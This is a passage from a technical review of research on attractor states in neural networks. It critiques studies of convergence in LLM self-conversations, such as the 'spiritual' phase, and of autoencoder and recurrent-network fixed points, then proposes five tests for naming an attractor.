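*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studied debates on 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty. In the main experiment, one participant supported a proposal and the other opposed it. Eight models debated copies of themselves, and seven of them also debated other models, in 17 pairings. The debates had 20 turns, except for Claude Opus 4.5's debates with itself, which had ten.

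To compare the messages, Ko and Geiping used a separate model to convert each one into an embedding, a vector of 384 numbers that reflects its meaning. They subtracted the average for each topic so that the remaining differences would reflect the models more than the topics. Conversations of different models started in the same region and then moved apart, including when the roles were neutral. Repeated runs of selected models ended in similar regions.

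Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like basins", but no model could fail their main test. They divide the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and its nearest rival's endpoints by the model's spread, which is the average squared distance from its endpoints to their centre. They count any ratio above 1 as separation, and all eight models pass. But the first distance equals the model's spread plus the rival's spread plus the squared distance between their centres, so the ratio can't be below 1. Two models with identical endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models scored lower.

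A second test gives weaker evidence that model identity matters more than topic. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to their own group than to any other. It was 0.07 when Ko and Geiping grouped endpoints by model and −0.03 when they grouped them by topic. Both scores are close to zero, so the groups overlap heavily.

If a model had one attractor for all topics, its conversations on different topics should draw closer together. From the first turn to the last, the spread across topics shrank for three models and grew for five. The debates also continued to drift away from their opening subjects. A model may still have a separate attractor for each topic, but showing that would require many different openings on one topic to lead to the same ending.

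In debates between different models, Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved from its usual endpoint towards its partner's, with 0 for no movement and 1 for the whole distance. The averages ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. If both models' endpoints were random draws from the same distribution, the measure would average about 0.5 even if neither model influenced the other.

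Changes in style are easier to interpret. A judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored Claude Haiku highest for commenting on the conversation itself, at 0.33 compared with 0.12 for the next model. Other models made more such comments when they debated Claude Haiku than when they debated copies of themselves. Averaged over all conversations, the judge's agreement score rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last. So even participants with opposing roles drifted towards agreement, which resembles the mutual praise between copies of Claude but is milder.

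### Which models reach the spiritual phase

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, tested whether models from other companies behave like Claude Opus 4. For each of seven models, they ran five conversations between two copies of the model. Each conversation opened with "Hello!" and lasted 60 messages, 30 from each copy, under a prompt that gave both copies complete freedom.

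Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read each finished transcript and assigned it to one of six ordered phases, from "initialization" to "symbolic compression". Lopez-Sola and colleagues counted the last two phases as the spiritual attractor. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached these phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly remained in earlier phases. The attractor is therefore not unique to Anthropic's models, and not all of Anthropic's models settle into it.

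The judge was also one of the models under test, as was the second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which tracked the phases through the conversation. These judges might recognise a spiritual style more readily when it resembles Claude's. Human ratings of a sample, or a judge from another company, would show whether this matters. A conversation that dwindles into short farewells can easily be mistaken for symbolic compression, so Lopez-Sola and colleagues accepted that label only if a sustained run of earlier messages had reached at least the fourth phase.

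The scale can also miss conversations that settle without becoming spiritual, so a low phase does not mean that a conversation failed to settle. In one Grok conversation, message after message begins "Let's stay inside the flood docket and watch", then describes the next stage of an imaginary lawsuit. The judge placed this conversation in phase 1, although its form had become highly repetitive.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also plotted the phase's rate of change against the phase. In the four models with spiritual endings, the rate approached zero near the top of the scale, which they interpret as convergence to a stable point. Part of this slowdown comes from the scale, because a conversation in the highest phase can't rise any further. These conversations also rarely fell back to lower phases, which is more informative than the slowdown.

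The opening message affected whether extra conversations with DeepSeek V4 Flash reached the spiritual phases. All five that began with "Hello!" reached them, but three that began with an arithmetic problem, under the same prompt, did not. Two others, in which the prompt assigned the role of a tax accountant or an accountant who helps clients evade taxes, also did not reach them.

The researchers then gave the models harmful requests with the finished conversation still in context. The share of safe responses rose more after spiritual conversations than after others. However, the spiritual conversations came largely from different models than the others, and an arithmetic conversation also made DeepSeek give harmful answers less often. A long, calm exchange of any kind might have a similar effect.

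### Evidence that an ending attracts

A common ending is an attractor only if disturbed runs return to it. To test this, researchers could let a conversation settle, change it once, and compare what follows with several undisturbed continuations, since random sampling makes even those differ. None of the four studies reports such a test. Wang and colleagues came closest by editing 5 per cent of the text, but they made new edits in every round, before the text had time to recover. Their results show that the cycle persists under steady noise but becomes somewhat less regular. Ko and Geiping's change of partner differs because it alters the map and not just the state.

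Changing a single message in a conversation may be too weak a test. If 50 earlier messages consist of thanks and silence, the model can resume the pattern by imitating them. The pattern would then become harder to disturb the longer it lasted. Researchers could separate this imitation from the model's own tendencies by also replacing or deleting part of the earlier transcript.

For paraphrasing, the starting texts should differ in wording but not in meaning. Wang and colleagues used many source texts, but a sentence about the US Senate and one about Australia naturally end in different cycles because paraphrasing preserves most of the meaning. One could instead start from ten human paraphrases of the same sentence. If all ten ended up alternating between the same two wordings, that pair's basin would cover many ways of expressing the idea. If each ended up in its own nearby pair, the model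 might only be changing a few words back and forth.

The DeepSeek runs and Anthropic's tests vary the openings of conversations somewhat, but neither measures a basin. Because replies are random, each opening leads to the spiritual phase with some probability, which can only be estimated from repeated runs. If three runs out of three fail to reach that phase, the probability could still be as high as 63 per cent (the one-sided 95 per cent limit). Anthropic's figure of 13 per cent presumably rests on many more conversations, but it depends on the mix of tasks and on the 50-turn limit. A useful measurement would report the probability for each kind of opening and for several lengths of conversation.

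None of the four studies connects its pattern to the models' internal activations. The embeddings come from a separate model that processes only the text, so identical messages get identical vectors whichever model wrote them. Lu and colleagues (2026), whom Ko and Geiping cite, identified a direction in activation space along which models drift during long conversations, particularly those about the model or the conversation itself. Researchers could measure movement along that direction as two copies of a model approach the spiritual phase, to see whether the drift coincides with the change in the conversation. They could then test whether the ending depends on the drift by pushing the activations back along the same direction.

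## Why an attractor is hard to name in human terms

Researchers have given names such as "Harry Potter", "Chinese" and "spiritual bliss" to attractors, or to states they believed were attractors. Such a name implies that inputs with that meaning should lead to the state, and that the state should affect the model's output in a matching way. Finding an attractor does not show that either is true.

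### Decoded attractors that look like textures

The most direct way to name an attractor of an autoencoder is to decode it and look at the result. This works for autoencoders that have memorised their training images, because the result is one of those images. But when Fumero and colleagues decoded attractors they had reached from random noise in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, they saw geometric patterns and textures. They claim in their introduction that such attractors reveal "semantic information", but they write in the appendix that the decoded images "don't show semantically meaningful patterns" and compare the images to elements of a basis.

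A basis is a set of vectors whose weighted sums can produce every vector in a space, but the individual vectors in it need not mean anything. Suppose that (1, 0) represents a cat and (0, 1) a dog. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) also form a basis, since half their sum is the cat vector and half their difference is the dog vector. This basis reproduces both vectors exactly, although neither of its elements represents a cat or a dog.

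To reproduce many images from few elements, a dictionary needs patterns that many images share. Almost every photograph contains smooth areas, edges and repeated textures, but only some contain a dog, and dogs appear in many positions and poses. Textures can therefore be better elements than concepts. One might also expect textures from this autoencoder because the diffusion model largely determines what a generated picture shows.

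Fumero and colleagues also describe attractors as prototypes, and support this with an upper bound on the reconstruction error of a new image. Apart from constants, the bound is the sum of two squared distances: from the image to the decoded version of its nearest attractor, and from the image's latent vector to that attractor. Both distances can be large even when the autoencoder reconstructs the image almost perfectly. The bound would also hold for random latent points, so it doesn't show that the attractors resemble the images.

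An attractor that looks unfamiliar could still have a describable basin. If most of the photographs that converge to one texture showed water, for example, "water" would be a reasonable first guess at a name. Testing this requires starting from real images, but Fumero and colleagues built their dictionary from noise, so their experiment doesn't show which photographs, if any, converge to its elements.

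### Repetition that the model never performs

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder normally encodes and decodes an image once, so the state it would reach after hundreds of passes may have little to do with its output. The one-unit step tanh(2z) is a simple example. Applied once, it takes 0.1 to 0.197 and 0.5 to 0.762, and applied repeatedly, it takes both toward the attractor 0.9575. It takes −0.1 to −0.197, which is closer to 0.197 than 0.762 is, even though −0.1 has a different attractor, −0.9575. If a model performs the step only once, inputs with different attractors can therefore produce more similar outputs than inputs with the same attractor.

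Repeatedly feeding a network's output back into it can usefully measure what the network stores, even if nobody would normally run it like that. For example, recovering photographs from a memorising autoencoder this way proves that its weights contain them. Explaining an ordinary output, however, requires evidence about the single pass that produced it.

Fumero and colleagues note that if a network uses rectified linear units and has no bias terms, its output for an input x is exactly J(x)x, where J(x) is the Jacobian at x. The eigenvectors of J(x) then describe the computation the network performs on x. But J(x) changes whenever a different set of units becomes active, so a description that holds for one input may not hold for another.

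### Different networks with the same behaviour

Even when a model repeats its step, a name may fit only the network that the researchers studied. For *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: remembering three bits, producing sine waves, and adding up one of two noisy inputs while ignoring the other. The networks covered four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, with 30 random seeds for each combination.

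They first compared the networks' geometry by measuring how well a linear transformation could match one network's states to another's. The geometry varied systematically with the architecture and activation function. On the adding task, a trained and an untrained network could be more alike than two trained networks with different activation functions.

The arrangement of fixed points varied much less. For the three-bit task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew each network as a graph with its fixed points as nodes. They started each network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded how often it moved to each of the others. The resulting graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions.

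Two networks that differ only by a change of coordinates can have the same arrangement of attractors but different geometry. If a second network holds the number eᶻ whenever the one-unit network holds z, its attractors lie at about 2.61 and 0.38 and the border between their basins lies at 1, so the attractors are no longer equally far from the border. The second network still has two attractors and one border, with the same slopes at these three points. An attractor's name therefore fits both networks if it describes the attractor's role, such as "the memory of a positive start", but not if it describes the attractor's position.

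There are two reasons for caution about this universality. First, the comparison required every network to have the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded those with an unusual number. Fewer than 10 per cent of the networks were discarded, but their fixed points were certainly arranged differently. Second, on the adding task, the arrangement varied with the activation function.

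Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found much greater differences. They first trained 10,000 two-unit networks to move from the state (1, 0) to the state (0, 1) in a fixed time. Some networks had an attractor near the target, some had a cycle near it, and in others the state passed through the target at the right moment and then decayed to zero. All these solutions are possible because the task doesn't require the state to stay at the target.

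They then trained 400 larger networks on each of three other tasks. In one task, a network received two pulses separated by a variable delay and had to identify the stronger one. One network stored the strength of the first pulse as an approximate fixed point, and another stored it as a cycle. Both performed well on the training range, but the second network's output began to oscillate with longer delays and stronger pulses.

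Turner and colleagues call their results "superficially opposite" to the earlier ones, and suggest that the choice of tasks and the use of unfamiliar inputs explain the difference. Their results for the adding task support this, because there they too found that networks differed in degree but not in kind.

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks to examine what makes networks more or less alike. When they made a task harder, for example by adding more bits to remember, the networks' dynamics became more alike but their weights became less alike. Using larger networks or constraining the weights in certain ways reduced both kinds of variation. They compared dynamics by fitting a linear system to each network's activity, which doesn't compare the fixed points directly.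 When networks had to report the size of the difference between two pulses as well as its sign, they developed additional line attractors.

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, searched for unusual solutions. They trained 40 ordinary networks on the adding task, and all developed the usual pair of line attractors, one for each input. They then trained new networks, penalizing them whenever a linear map could predict an ordinary network's activity from the new networks' activity. The penalty excluded the activity that directly produces the output.

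The penalty led to networks that oscillated instead of settling. On the three-bit task, an ordinary network had the usual attractor for each of the eight outputs. One penalised network had no attractors at these outputs, and another had an unstable fixed point at each. Both still performed the task, with slight errors in their outputs. Good performance on a memory task therefore does not prove that a network uses attractors, but ordinary training produced them so consistently that they are a sensible first hypothesis for such a task.

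A researcher can name an attractor by describing its role and checking whether it recurs in independently trained networks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) recommends a similar approach after finding several internal structures for the same task, along with one feature that appeared in most training runs. This check takes little compute for networks with a few hundred units, but usually too much for a large language model.

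### Behaviour in the path or at the border

Sometimes a network has attractors, but the behaviour of interest depends on something else. In the sentiment classifiers, "not" and "very" act by pushing the state off the line of slow points. The penalised networks of Qian and Pehlevan are a more extreme case. In one task, a network had to remember an angle during a delay. Ordinary networks held the angle as a position on a ring of fixed points. In a penalised network, the state kept rotating, and the direction that encoded the angle rotated with it. The penalised network had only unstable fixed points, so a search for attractors would have missed the memory.

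In another of Turner and colleagues' tasks, a network received a "ready" pulse and then a "set" pulse, and had to wait the same interval again before producing a "go" pulse. One network followed the same path through its latent space during both intervals, and this path led to the "go" pulse. This worked for the intervals used in training, but if the "set" pulse came too late, the network produced "go" before "set" arrived. The error depends on the timing along the path, so naming the final state would not explain it.

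When a network sorts its inputs into categories, the border between two basins often explains which category an input gets. Suppose one network has attractors at −0.9575 and 0.9575 with a border at 0, and another has the same attractors with a border at 0.5. A state that starts at 0.3 ends at the positive attractor in the first network and at the negative one in the second. Even perfect names for the attractors would describe the possible answers but not the rule that assigns inputs to them.

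Paths can have names too. Turner and colleagues simplified each network's motion into a graph by merging states that have the same output and the same past and future under every sequence of inputs. Each node therefore has a behavioural meaning, such as "waiting for the second pulse", even if the state never settles there. The 400 networks trained on each task produced only a few different graphs.

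### Labels that come from the chosen examples

When examples of a concept lead to similar states, the concept may not be the right name for those states, because the examples usually have more than one thing in common. Chytas and Singh's seven prompts about Harry Potter, for instance, may also share magic, British schools or children's fiction. Separating these possibilities would require prompts about a British school without magic, or about magic in another setting.

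Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, examined when a network's own coordinates match the variables behind its task. Each trial had a hidden point with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. Over 20 time steps, a fixed random network scrambled noisy measurements of the point and passed them to a recurrent network. The recurrent network then had to report which side of each of several straight lines the point was on.

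Answering many such questions about one point requires knowing roughly where it is, and the mathematics shows why noise helps. Let p be the probability, given the measurements, that the point lies on the positive side of a line. If each measurement has noise of standard deviation σ, the estimated distance from the line after t measurements is

(σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed variable falls with probability p. Suppose σ is 0.2 and t is 4, so that σ/√t is 0.1, and the two lines are x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. Probabilities of 0.841 and 0.977 correspond to 1 and 2 standard deviations, so the estimated point is (0.1, 0.2). Without noise, both probabilities would be 1 and would reveal only which quarter of the plane the point is in.

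Two nonparallel lines are enough in two dimensions. In general, there must be at least as many independent questions as hidden variables. A linear decoder can read the estimate from the network's state because the network computes each probability by applying a sigmoid to a weighted sum of its units, and the sigmoid has nearly the same shape as the cumulative normal curve.

The trained networks matched this theory well. Vafidis and colleagues fitted a linear decoder for x₁ and x₂ on three quarters of the plane and tested it on the remaining quarter. Across five networks, it explained a median of 96 per cent of the variance there, compared with 97 per cent when they fitted it on all four quarters. They also searched for fixed points and found a two-dimensional sheet. Activity changed slowly along the sheet and decayed quickly towards it. Networks trained without noise didn't develop this sheet.

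This is good evidence that attractor coordinates can match task variables when a network is trained on enough different questions about them. Individual units still responded to mixtures of both variables, so the match would have been hard to see by examining units one at a time. The variables could also be decoded accurately from small transformers, but Vafidis and colleagues searched for fixed points only in recurrent networks.

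The researchers chose the names x₁ and x₂. Vafidis and colleagues suggest thinking of the variables as food and water rewards. A linear decoder that can recover both can equally well recover their sum ("total reward") and their difference ("preference for food"). The network's state determines the sheet and the position on it, but not which pair of axes people should use to describe that position.

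### What sparse autoencoder features add

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs each activation of a language model by adding up a small number of directions, called features, in different strengths. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

This method avoids some of the problems with attractors because it works on activations from a single normal pass and can describe one activation with several labels. A Chinese text about Harry Potter might activate one feature for the language and another for the books, whereas a state belongs to only one basin. But a feature is only a direction, and its label doesn't indicate whether the model would correct a small push away from it. The labels also come from selected examples. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features, although requiring that few be active at once may make them more likely.

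Some research already combines the two methods. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured activation plateaus along sparse autoencoder directions in their study of error correction. Fumero and colleagues propose repeating the sparse autoencoder's own decoding and encoding, which risks erasing features regardless of what they represent. For example, if the encoder subtracts 0.1 from every feature's strength to suppress weak features, and the decoder doesn't make up for the loss, repetition reduces a strength of 1 to 0.9, then 0.8, and eventually 0.

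It may be more informative to find an attractor of a step that the model itself repeats, such as the loop in a looped model, and then list the sparse autoencoder features active there. The autoencoder would first have to reconstruct those states accurately, and one trained only on early passes through the loop might not.

### Five tests for a named attractor

The problems above suggest five tests:

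1. The model performs the repetition in normal use.
2. The state attracts, so that the model returns to it after small pushes in any direction, or in any direction across it if it is a line or a sheet.
3. Normal inputs bring the model to the state, or close to it, before it produces its output.
4. Interventions change behaviour as predicted. A push across the border of the basin should change the output, and a push that stays inside should have little lasting effect.
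5. The label predicts where new inputs will lead, including inputs chosen to separate it from similar labels.

A claim that an attractor explains a model's ordinary answers has to pass all five. Some claims need to pass fewer. A claim that a network has memorised a photograph, for example, doesn't depend on the first or third.

In the table, "partly" means the evidence is indirect or covers only some cases, and "open" means the experiments described so far don't settle the question.

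| Claim | Model repeats the step | State attracts | Normal inputs reach it | Intervention works | Label predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield networks recall stored patterns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autoencoders store training photographs | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion's autoencoder has attractors for concepts | No | Open | Open | Open | No |
| Sentiment classifiers keep a total on a line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
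| Multi-task networks store two variables on a sheet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | Yes |
| Intent networks have an attractor for each intent | Yes | Yes | Open | Open | No |
| A puzzle-solving loop settles on wrong answers | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Open |
| Averages of prompts are concept attractors | No | Open | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Language models have basins for languages | No | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
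| Copies of Claude converge on "spiritual bliss" | Partly | Open | Partly | Open | Partly |

Some entries are matters of judgement. The sentiment classifiers get "partly" for intervention because the researchers removed the directions for words like "not" but did not move the state along the line itself. The averages of prompts get "partly" because the researchers changed the output by adding or subtracting them but did not test for the border of a basin. The conversations between copies of Claude get "partly" for repetition because the model replies to each message, but someone has to connect the two copies.

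The attractors of the intent networks lack names, while states that may not be attractors, such as those in the regions for languages, can have good ones. For languages, "region" is a safer word than "basin" until someone shows that the layers bring nearby states in those regions closer together.

Only one test remains to be run on the multi-task networks, and it would be fairly easy. A researcher could push the state along the sheet in the direction that the decoder associates with x₁, for instance from 0.1 to 0.3. If the sheet stores the network's estimate, the network should change its answers only for the lines that lie between the old and new points. A push of the same length at right angles to the sheet should fade within a few time steps and leave every answer unchanged.
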